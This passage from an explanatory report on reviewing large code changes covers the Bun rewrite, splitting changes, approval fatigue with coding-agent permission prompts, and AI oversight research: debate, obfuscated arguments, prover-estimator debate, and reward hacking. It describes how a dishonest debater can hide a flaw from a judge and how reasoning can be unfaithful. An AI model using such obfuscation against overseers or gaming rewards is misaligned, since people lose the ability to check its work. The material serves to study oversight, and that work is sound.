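Sumner says Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, looked inside his copy and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public, which supports Sumner's statement. Claude Code's typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" otherwise.

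Prisma, a database company, provides evidence from outside Anthropic. Its engineers had run into memory leaks in the old version and network connections that did not recover after a virtual machine paused. They tested the Rust version on the same problems, found that it handled them, and put it into production.

By July, the coming release fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig version. One was in the tool that packages a program's files together. After 2,000 runs in one process, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. But the fixes cannot all be credited to the code Sumner merged, because the team kept working on it for weeks afterward. Subtracting the 19 regressions from the 128 fixes would not give a useful score, since the bugs fixed range from crashes to help text in the wrong color.

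The first stable release came on 20 August, after several missed dates. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that more than 2,900 issues had been fixed since version 1.3 and that Claude Code's typical processor use fell by more than half. They attribute that drop mainly to changes in how Bun manages memory, not to the change of language. Sumner (2026) announced the latest release in *Bun v1.4.3* on 10 October. It fixes another 166 issues, but that total does not show how many the rewrite caused.

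So far, no publicly known failure suggests that the merge was a disaster, and some users are clearly better off. Sumner's decision looks reasonable in hindsight, but he made it without reading all the code, and five months is too short to test Liu's prediction about hard-to-explain failures.

### What Sumner permitted and what he could vouch for

The merge made the Rust code the version of Bun that the team would develop from then on, but did not release it to ordinary users. Sumner says he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not yet to release it. The decisions to move Claude Code to the new version and to publish Bun 1.4 came later and could draw on weeks of further testing and use.

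On 14 May, he could vouch for the instructions he had read and the process he had watched and corrected. He could say that the AI reviewers had caught real mistakes, that the full test suite had run and passed on every platform, and that the part of the code he had compared with the original looked right to him. He could also take responsibility for the result. He could not say that any human had read the whole change, or that the new version matched the old one in places the tests did not cover.

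People who saw the merge in May had much less information. According to the pull request's description, reproduced in Hulk in Public's *I've Given Up on Bun*, the tests passed on all platforms, and the program was smaller and ran at least as fast. The description promised a blog post with details "soon", and Sumner's account of how he had reviewed the code appeared on 8 July.

Sumner waited until every test passed before merging, so the merge is good evidence that the code had no faults that would make a test fail. But he merged the code with the fault in `debug_assert!`, so the merge is almost no evidence that the code was free of similar faults.

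## Does splitting a large change improve its review?

Splitting a large change leaves the same amount of code to review. If the Bun rewrite had been split into changes of 100 lines, each would have been short enough to read, but there would have been more than 10,000 to approve. Splitting can still help if reviewers notice more in small parts, if several people share the work, or if a machine can check some parts so that nobody has to read them.

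### Ways to split a change

In *Small CLs*, its published guidance for engineers, Google advises that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large (a CL, or changelist, is Google's name for a proposed change). The number of files also matters, so a 200-line change may be fine in one file but too large if spread across 50. Google cares more that each change is self-contained, and it lets reviewers reject a change just for being too large.

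An author can split a change by purpose, with a bug fix in one part and a new feature in another, or by layer. In Google's example, adding multiplication and division to a calculator app means changing the data format, the service that does the arithmetic, the interface between programs and the buttons on the screen. The author can make one change for each layer or one for each operation. Splitting both ways gives eight small changes, one for each layer of each operation.

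Google also recommends separating mechanical edits, such as moving or renaming code, from edits that change what the program does. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, has the same rule. In our example, a reversed comparison among 3,000 renamed lines would look like one more rename.

Parts that depend on one another can form a stack, in which each change builds on the one below. The author can send the first part for review and start writing the second without waiting. But each part must leave the system working, and the parts have to merge in order, so a delay to one part holds up every part above it.

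*How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) measured these delays in 15 projects from three open-source communities. Stacked changes typically took 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size, but the difference varied a lot. In OpenStack, which makes cloud-computing software, the median time from submission to a final decision for changes of 30 to 99 lines was 324 hours for stacked changes and 180 for single ones. In ONAP, a telecommunications project, it was about 25 hours for both. Developers may use stacks for harder work, so stacking may not have caused the delay. The researchers did not measure whether reviewers found more defects.

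### How much of the 12,000 lines is left to read?

In our example, renaming and generated files make up 10,000 of the 12,000 lines. The author can put the renaming in a separate change, along with the script that did it. A machine then runs the script on the old code and compares the result with the submitted lines. If they are identical, the reviewer has to examine only the script. A machine can check the generated files in a similar way, by running the generator again and comparing its output with the submitted files. This works only if the generator always produces the same output from the same input, so the team has to use a fixed version of the generator and keep things like dates out of the files.

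An identical result shows that the submitted lines came from the script or the generator, but either can be wrong. For example, the script might rename a data field throughout the code but leave the old name in the stored data. The comparison would succeed, but the pipeline would look for a field that does not exist.

Once the renaming merges, it no longer appears in later diffs. The remaining 2,000 lines are the filter logic, the permissions and the tests. Google advises keeping tests in the same change as the code they test, so the filter change could still have nearly 2,000 lines, more than Google usually likes. A machine can also run the new tests with the old filter, where tests of new behavior should fail, and reverse a comparison in the new filter to see whether any test fails. The reviewer still has to look over what the tests expect, but she can spend most of her time on the 600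 lines of filter logic and permissions.

For some lines, a machine comparison works better than reading. Suppose, as before, that 200 of 1,000 such changes contain a serious defect and that the reviewer notices 70% of the defects in what she reads. Suppose also that 180 of the defects are in the 600 risky lines, and that the comparisons expose all of the other 20, which are in the renaming and generated files. The reviewer catches 126 defects and the comparisons catch 20, so she approves 854 changes, of which 54 (6.3%) are flawed. If she spent 30 hours reading all 12,000 lines herself, 7% of the changes she approved would be flawed, because she would also miss 30% of the defects in the mechanical parts. This is a best case, since a comparison cannot expose a mistake in the generator.

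The same checks can work on one large pull request if the author marks which lines are mechanical. But if the renaming and the new logic change the same lines, a machine can't check the renaming until someone separates the two.

### Do people find more defects in separate parts?

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested splitting by purpose with 28 people, of whom 12 were professional developers and 16 were graduate students. The participants first learned the code of a small arcade game by adding three features to it. They then reviewed a new behavior for one of the game's enemies and a reorganization of code that all the enemies shared. Together these came to about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and half received two.

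| Result (14 people in each group) | One pull request | Two pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| Wrongly reported issues | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms, or wrongly reported issues, was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). For example, one reviewer of the combined change complained that only one class used a certain function, when several did. Screen recordings showed that people with two pull requests opened more related files, which may be why they raised fewer false alarms. But the evidence is fairly weak, because there were only seven false alarms in total and the researchers compared several outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

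Although the defect counts were similar, the groups were too small to rule out that splitting cuts the number of defects found by half or raises it by about a quarter. Everyone could also read the whole change in a quarter of an hour, so splitting had no chance to improve coverage. The experiment is better evidence about whether mixing two purposes confuses reviewers than about whether dividing a 12,000-line change helps them.

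An earlier study by Tao and Kim was more encouraging. As di Biase and colleagues describe it, students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when a mixed change was separated into groups. Both results could be right, because a person can understand what a change is for and still not notice what is wrong with it. The jEdit experiment also gives some reason to expect a benefit, because people noticed more in a small change than in larger ones, although the small and large changes contained different code. In a more direct test, one group would review a large change whole and another would review the same change in parts, with some planted defects contained in a single part and others involving two.

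### Splitting what agents write

Both agents and people often put several tasks into one change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agent-written pull requests combined multiple tasks, and that "too large" was among the top three reasons for rejecting them. *Atomizer* (2026) cites estimates that between 11% and 40% of commits mix unrelated purposes.

One remedy is to give the agent smaller tasks. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes how the programmers Ronacher and Hashimoto divide work into reviewable chunks before handing it over. One programmer quoted there doesn't ask an agent to build a whole feature, partly because smaller chunks are easier to review and understand. This is sensible advice from experienced people, but nobody in these accounts measured whether it helps reviewers catch more problems.

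Splitting a finished change is harder. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) combined each of 800 series of human developers' commits into a single diff and asked AI agents to divide it again. The agents' commits almost always applied cleanly in order, but they only partly matched the developers' grouping. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what random grouping would achieve, the four setups scored between 0.29 and 0.46. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because two developers can reasonably divide the same change differently. A common mistake was to keep edits together because they were in the same file. In 35% of the series, at least one file had edits from different commits, so splitting by file would have wrongly put those edits in the same commit.

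A split change can also fail when only some of its parts are in place. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, describe a program with a list of storage systems and a setting that chooses one. One edit replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list, and another does the same in the setting. Whichever edit is applied first, the setting then refers to an entry that isn't in the list, and the program fails to load. When the researchers applied four existing splitting methods to agent-written changes, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting series had at least one broken step. Their own tool avoids this by reordering or regrouping the steps, or by joining neighboring steps if that fails. It checks only that the program's tests can load, not that they pass.

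Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the split versions were useful. They asked two AI models to repair 453 agent-written changes that had broken existing tests. With the split version, one model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. Because every step could run, the tool could try the failing tests at different steps and identify the commit that had probably caused the fault. Part of the gain may have come from giving the model this information. It helps trace a fault that a test has already exposed, but a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody knows about.

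Splitting a pull request into more commits does not seem to make it more likely to merge. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging. But developers also add commits when reviewers ask for corrections, so the extra commits may reflect existing problems with the pull request rather than reduce its chance of merging.

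Another option is to keep the change whole and sort its edits for the reviewer. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), Harness, a company that sells code-hosting tools, groups the edits within a pull request by risk instead of by file. If the tool ranks the risks correctly, this could direct a reviewer to the 600 risky lines without adding approvals.

### A flaw that neither part contains

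Suppose the new filter in our example removes documents that contain private information, such as medical records. So that the team can check its decisions, the filter saves every rejected document in the pipeline's log folder. The permission lines let outside contractors read that folder, because they are trying to find out why the pipeline is slow. Simplified, the two lines are:

```
save(rejected_document, "pipeline/logs")        // filter
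allow("contractors", "read", "pipeline/logs")   // permissions
```

The person reviewing the filter thinks only employees can open the log folder, so saving the documents there looks safe. The person reviewing the permissions thinks the folder holds just timings and error messages, so opening it to contractors looks harmless. Both approve, and once both parts merge, the contractors can read documents that the team meant to keep private. The tests still pass, because one set checks that rejected documents don't reach the model and the other checks that contractors can open the logs.

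After the split, neither reviewer can find the flaw from her part alone. A reviewer of the whole change would have both lines, though she could still miss the flaw because they may be thousands of lines apart.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of parts. A change with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parts have 10 pairs and 20 parts have 190. If four reviewers each take five of the 20 parts, each reviewer sees both parts of only 10 pairs. Together they cover 40 pairs, and nobody sees both parts of the other 150. One person who reviews all 20 parts sees every pair, but she has to remember part 3 when she reaches part 17, perhaps a week later.

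Most pairs of parts have little to do with each other. The filter and the permissions conflict because they use the same folder. A machine can list the files, folders, data fields and accounts that each part uses, so that a person can concentrate on the parts that share something. The list will miss some items, such as a folder whose name the program builds only while it runs.

Reviewers already rely on knowledge of code outside the diff. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on agent-written pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing file, function or other item outside the change. A check of the method suggested that it missed about four in ten such comments and that about a fifth of those it counted were mistakes, so the true share may be nearer 9%. One reviewer's entire comment told the author to use a function that already existed in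 an untouched file. Such comments were more common in larger codebases, with the odds rising by about a third for every tenfold increase in the number of code files.

These comments show what reviewers mentioned, which is only part of what they needed to know. Farrag did not study splitting, but splitting puts more of the relevant code outside each diff, and can put it where a search won't find it. If the filter and the permissions are under review at the same time, neither is in the shared codebase yet. A reviewer of the filter could search that codebase for every use of the log folder and still not learn about the contractors.

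### Approving by reflex

Requests for approval can also be too small. Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask the user for permission before each command. Each request takes only seconds to read, but after many of them, people stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people think harder about the larger decision, though the difference could also arise because most individual commands are harmless and because users may reject a safe plan when they want something else.

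Anthropic also reports a more direct test of attention, a coding study in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was using the results to promote an automatic check that would replace most of the prompts. Still, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

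Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can alter almost anything on a computer.

These rates do not carry over to code review, because approving a command takes seconds and reading a 100-line change takes minutes. But they show that people can miss an obvious danger in a request short enough to read in full. Splitting a change might let a reviewer read every line, but if the repetition halved her detection rate, her approval could be weaker evidence than if she had read only the riskiest lines with full attention.

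### When splitting helps

Splitting helps most when it lets a machine do part of the checking, as with the renaming and the generated files. It also makes sense when a change serves several purposes and each part works without the others. There is less reason to split a 100-line change, because a reviewer can already read all of it, though she may raise fewer false alarms if the parts are separate.

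Parts that share data or access should stay together where possible. The 40 permission lines take six minutes to read, so the person who reviews the filter could easily review them too. Each part should also be large enough to need a real decision. A team that splits 3,000 lines of renaming into 30 changes gets 30 approvals that need little thought, and reviewers may get used to approving automatically.

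Someone also has to review how the parts fit together, as a separate task with its own time and approval. Otherwise each reviewer can assume that another is doing it. The person doing this review needs access to all the parts before the last one takes effect. She can start from the list of things that the parts share, such as the log folder, and ask what each part puts there, who can read it, and what happens while only some of the parts are in place. She can then assemble them in a test copy of the system, sign in as a contractor, and try to open a rejected document.

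The fit review has to cover the versions that will merge. A fit review from Monday does not cover a permission line that someone adds on Thursday. In the projects that Belhouchette and colleagues studied, about a third of stacked changes ended up on top of different code than they started on.

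## Can a judgment of the whole be built from judgments of its parts?

When a team splits a large change into parts, somebody still has to judge how the parts fit together, and that can also be too much for one person. Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems face the same problem when an output is too long or too specialized for a human to evaluate. One of their proposals is to divide the judgment as well, so that people judge only small pieces and AI systems help combine the results.

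This idea is called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a tutorial from the research organization Ought, defines it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into "many small and mostly independent tasks". In recursive decomposition, people or AI systems keep dividing the pieces until each is small enough for a person to judge. This produces a tree of questions, with the original at the root and the smallest at the leaves.

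### One question as a tree

Suppose the reviewer of our 12,000-line change wants to know whether outsiders can read the documents that the new filter rejects. She could divide the question like this:

```
Can outsiders read the documents that the filter rejects?
    Where does the filter save them?          -> pipeline/logs
    Can outsiders read pipeline/logs?         -> yes
        Which accounts can read it?           -> employees, contractors
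        Do any of these belong to outsiders?  -> yes, contractors
```

A person who has never seen the rest of the change can answer each leaf question in a few minutes. The answers are then combined to answer the question at the root. Contractors are outsiders and can read the folder, and the rejected documents are in the folder, so the answer is yes. Nobody could have asked about that folder before learning where the filter saves rejected documents. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a general procedure that generates subquestions one at a time, so that later ones can depend on earlier answers.

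Dividing a review by question can expose a flaw that dividing it by file would hide, but only if somebody thinks of the question. If the root question is "Is this change safe?" and no branch covers the log folder, every answer below the root can be correct and the conclusion still wrong.

### OpenAI's book summaries

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried recursive decomposition on novels. Their model, GPT-3, could take in only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and the books they trained it on averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. It then summarized the summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary was left, usually at the third level above the passages. For context, the researchers also gave the model its own summaries of earlier parts of the book.

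People gave feedback on single steps, either by writing summaries for the system to imitate or by choosing the better of two summaries it had written. They judged each summary only against its direct input, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a batch of summaries at higher levels. They took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to compare two summaries, while reading a whole book took more than 12 hours.

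Checking a whole book this way still takes about as long as reading it and writing a summary, since 200 passages at four minutes each take more than 13 hours. The researchers saved time because people judged only a sample of steps during training, and the model then summarized new books on its own.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but on average they were clearly worse than those people wrote. Many read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every step ended up in the final summary.

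Some of these mistakes were hard to spot at higher levels of summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A person reviewing the next level would find a proposal plausible in a novel about marriage and have no reason to object. Summaries can also leave out a main theme of the book, such as resentment that builds through dozens of small details, because each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary.

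Wu and colleagues would have liked people to consult the original text when summaries were contradictory or confusing. That would have caught some errors, but a marriage proposal in a summary is neither contradictory nor confusing, so it would not have prompted anyone to check.

### Judging one disputed step

Debate is a way to avoid judging every part. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. In a recursive debate, the two sides narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the human can check directly.

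*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI system writes a large pull request, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a library call. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version of the library, so the human now has to check only the version number.

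If each round halves the part in dispute, ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows more generally that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits of the transcript a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. But the theory it builds on assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any flaw.

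Recent experiments with limited debaters have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had 507 people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. About half started with a false belief. Participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns a side, were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before the debate. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

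Debate improved its readers' accuracy, but only to about eight points above chance. They had also started ten points below the people with the single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Among AI judges without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. They measured how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, giving both kinds equal weight. Adding a critic to the answering model's defense raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge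 checked its claims. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Debate can also be part of a model's training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate training with ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues report that the models trained with debate did less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly).

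These results are encouraging for short debates, and even for single objections. But in the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, the judge saw the whole question and a brief exchange about it. Neither team tested whether people can reach a sound judgment of something large by settling one small dispute about one of its details.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020 a group at OpenAI tried structured, recursive debates about physics questions, such as how a ball moves on a string, with humans as both debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that the dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error, with no sign of where the error was. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

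Their simplest illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number has factors without finding them. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has none. He divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Of these 1,000 claims, 999 are true. The honest debater knows that one is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody can do that in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

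Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the argument looks odd. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, the debater repeatedly picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and argues from it. If his answer is wrong, some subclaims will almost certainly be false, but he doesn't need to know which, and his opponent may not know either.

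Honest arguments can be just as long as dishonest ones. In two honest arguments the researchers wrote out for comparison, less than half of the tree had 20 to 30 statements, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a leaf to side with the honest debater. With either kind of argument, one debater says it probably contains no serious mistake and the other says it probably does. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one.

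Code reviewers can end up in this position without being dishonest. In May, a critic of the Bun rewrite could be confident that its million new lines contained bugs but unable to name one.

Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that people can trust a large argument only when checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. It would if the argument is fairly small, or if many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong.

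### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of them necessary, and a person judges each one correctly with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that she judges all of them correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With 200 steps, the chance of getting them all right is 13%. To be 95% sure of getting all 100 right, she could make only about one mistake in 2,000 judgments.

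The 63% is the chance that she misjudges at least one step, not the share of her approved conclusions that are wrong. If all 100 steps are sound, her mistakes are false alarms. She also notices a single wrong step 99% of the time, provided she judges every step. Mistakes are more dangerous when each answer becomes the input to the next judgment, as with the book summaries, because the person making that judgment can't see that the input was wrong.

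Having three people judge each step and taking the majority view can repair much of this, because a mistake gets through only if at least two of them are wrong about the same step. If their errors are independent, this happens on about three steps in 10,000, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to 97%. But if all three make the same mistakes, the second and third judges add nothing. The table also shows the case in between, where half of each judge's mistakes are on steps that everyone gets wrong.

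| Judges per step | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 97% | 60% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 61% | 37% |

*Chance that the majority is right on all 100 steps, if each judge is right 99% of the time*

In the middle column, a thousand judges would do no better than five. Judges are especially likely to make the same errors when they are copies of one AI model or have all read the same misleading description.

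Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. This is weak evidence against redundancy, because the researchers had planted the judges' starting beliefs. In half of the panels, a narrow majority began with the false belief, so a majority vote started near 50% accuracy whatever the panel's size. Their comparison of different kinds of panels is more informative. In seven-judge panels with a mix of models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, possibly by chance. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

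People's separate answers to the same question can also be combined. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and gave more weight to the confident ones. The groups were right 65.3% of the time, only four points better than the 61.3% for individuals in the same kind of data. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not help.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the obfuscated-arguments problem by changing who has to find the error. In their protocol, one AI system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. That subclaim is divided next, and the process repeats until the last level, where a human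 judges the chosen subclaim. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it was right about the direction of the error.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Under the older rules, the honest side lost in this situation because it could not find the flaw. Here, the estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Since the prover is also guessing, whichever subclaim it picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If it repeats the trick at the next level, the error there is at most about one point.

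The estimator could abuse this by giving low probabilities to everything, including sound arguments. The protocol can correct for that only if small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with ρ (rho). If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε, even if the errors fall in the worst possible pattern.

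For a conclusion that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100. A 1% doubt about each step can then leave the conclusion completely in doubt, because in the worst case exactly one step is always wrong. The paper's contrasting example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. For that claim ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim.

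The main theorem has two parts. In a tree with *d* levels of division, an honest prover with a stable argument can count on an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and holds the prover's average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can make smaller by computing more. A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly can therefore earn about 80% of what a fully honest one can, so training for a high score should favor honesty.

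This rests on several assumptions. The human must judge the leaf correctly. The honest prover must be able to answer every subquestion in its own tree. Training must lead the two systems to the kind of equilibrium the theory describes. The number of subclaims at each level must also stay small, because each additional subclaim multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by eight.

Stability is the hardest requirement for code to meet, because one reversed comparison can ruin a filter. Without stability, the protocol still limits what a dishonest prover can earn, but it errs on the side of rejecting sound arguments. An argument in which every line matters is about as unstable as possible, and the protocol then needs about as many debates to produce a useful training signal as checking branches at random would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could supply overlapping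 tests, so that doubt about any single test matters little. For claims in which every step counts, such as mathematical proofs, they suggest proofs that a machine can check.

Their first version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who have since become coauthors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026. A follow-up, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), describes a new protocol and argues that no other protocol that can only ask for human judgments, without examining how people reach them, can do better on the same class of problems.

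All of this is still theoretical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to future work both experiments with language models and the question of which real tasks have stable arguments. The protocol also doesn't yet protect against systematic errors by human judges, or against debaters who hide information in the subclaims.

### What the person at the root can claim

Suppose the reviewer approves the 12,000-line change based on ten reports that an AI system compiled from smaller ones. She can say that she read the ten reports, that together they cover what she needed to know, and that their findings support approval, but she can't say that she judged the code as a whole. If she also followed some branches of the reports down to the code, she can say how many, how she chose them and what she found. She can give an error rate for the judgments below hers only if somebody has measured it, for example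 with planted defects.

She would probably refuse the change if a report mentioned a serious problem or if two reports contradicted each other, but probably not because of the reversed comparison. Someone who misread the comparison could still report that the filter "removes low-quality documents", and that report would look the same as a correct one. Her approval is therefore good evidence about how the reports fit together, but it is only as good as the lower judgments on whether their contents are correct.

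A person who settles a debate by checking a version number knows even less first-hand, because she has checked only which version is running. That is evidence about the rest of the pull request only if the opposing system was able to find the worst flaw and chose to raise it. The theorem about prover-estimator debate concerns average payoffs over many debates, so it does not guarantee that the verdict in any one of them is correct.

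A tree makes mistakes easier to trace. Wu and colleagues point out that a person who finds a doubtful fact in a book summary can trace it to the original passage. With the log folder, a team could find which leaf had the wrong answer, or that nobody had asked the question. This works only if the recorded answers are the ones that led to the conclusion, and a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports a much closer match when the model answered each subquestion without seeing the others, though the model kept only part of the accuracy gain it got from reasoning in one piece.

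## What do specialist reviewers, human or AI, add?

The result of a judgment depends on who judges each part, however the team divides it. For a risky change, a team can add more reviewers or look for ones who notice different things. Experiments with human reviewers suggest that adding a different kind of reviewer often helps more than adding another of the same kind.

### Two reviewers or four

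*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997) describes how researchers at the University of Maryland and Bell Labs compared inspection teams of different sizes on a real project in the mid-1990s. Six developers at Lucent were writing a compiler for the company's telephone switches, and they and five colleagues inspected the code. For each of 88 inspections, the researchers formed teams of one, two or four randomly chosen reviewers. They also varied whether one or two teams inspected the code and, with two teams, whether the author made repairs before the second team began.

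Teams of four did not find significantly more defects than teams of two. Two teams also did no better than one team with the same total number of people. Reviewers working alone found the fewest defects, and the researchers dropped that arrangement after seven inspections. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

The researchers suspected that the team meetings explained the result. Larger teams dismissed more of the issues their members raised, and some of those may have been real defects. Duplicated effort does not explain the result, because teammates seldom reported the same defect when they read the code alone before meeting.

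Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, then looked for what explained the number of defects found. Team size still made no significant difference (*p* = 0.61). The code's length, its function in the compiler and the presence of two particular reviewers all mattered. The researchers picked those two out of eleven because including them improved the statistical model, which probably exaggerates their importance. But the reviewers clearly differed in what they noticed. Some mostly raised points about style and maintenance, others raised many issues that were rejected at the meetings, and one found almost as many true defects as maintenance issues.

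Every reviewer in the experiment did the same job, with no special role or checklist, so the results do not show what a reviewer with a different job would have added.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested an easy way to make reviewers different, by telling them to look for security problems. In the study, 150 people, most of them experienced developers, reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a web service. The code had two planted flaws. When a database request failed, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

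| Instructions | People | Noticed the password in the log | Noticed MD5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues found that telling reviewers to look for security problems raised their chance of noticing a given flaw from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. The paper describes these reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Giving reviewers a checklist made no significant difference, even though each checklist had items that pointed to the two flaws.

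The experiment does not show whether the instruction makes reviewers miss problems unrelated to security, because the researchers had removed all the others they knew of from the code. In ordinary work, a reviewer thinking only about security might find the password in the log but overlook a reversed comparison. Also, 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually careful.

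Reviewers who were told to look for security problems still missed a flaw in almost half the cases where they could have noticed one. Those who missed the MD5 flaw mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws. The one person who noticed the password in the log without being prompted worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. An instruction can direct reviewers' attention to security, but they also need to know what a security problem looks like.

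### Required specialists

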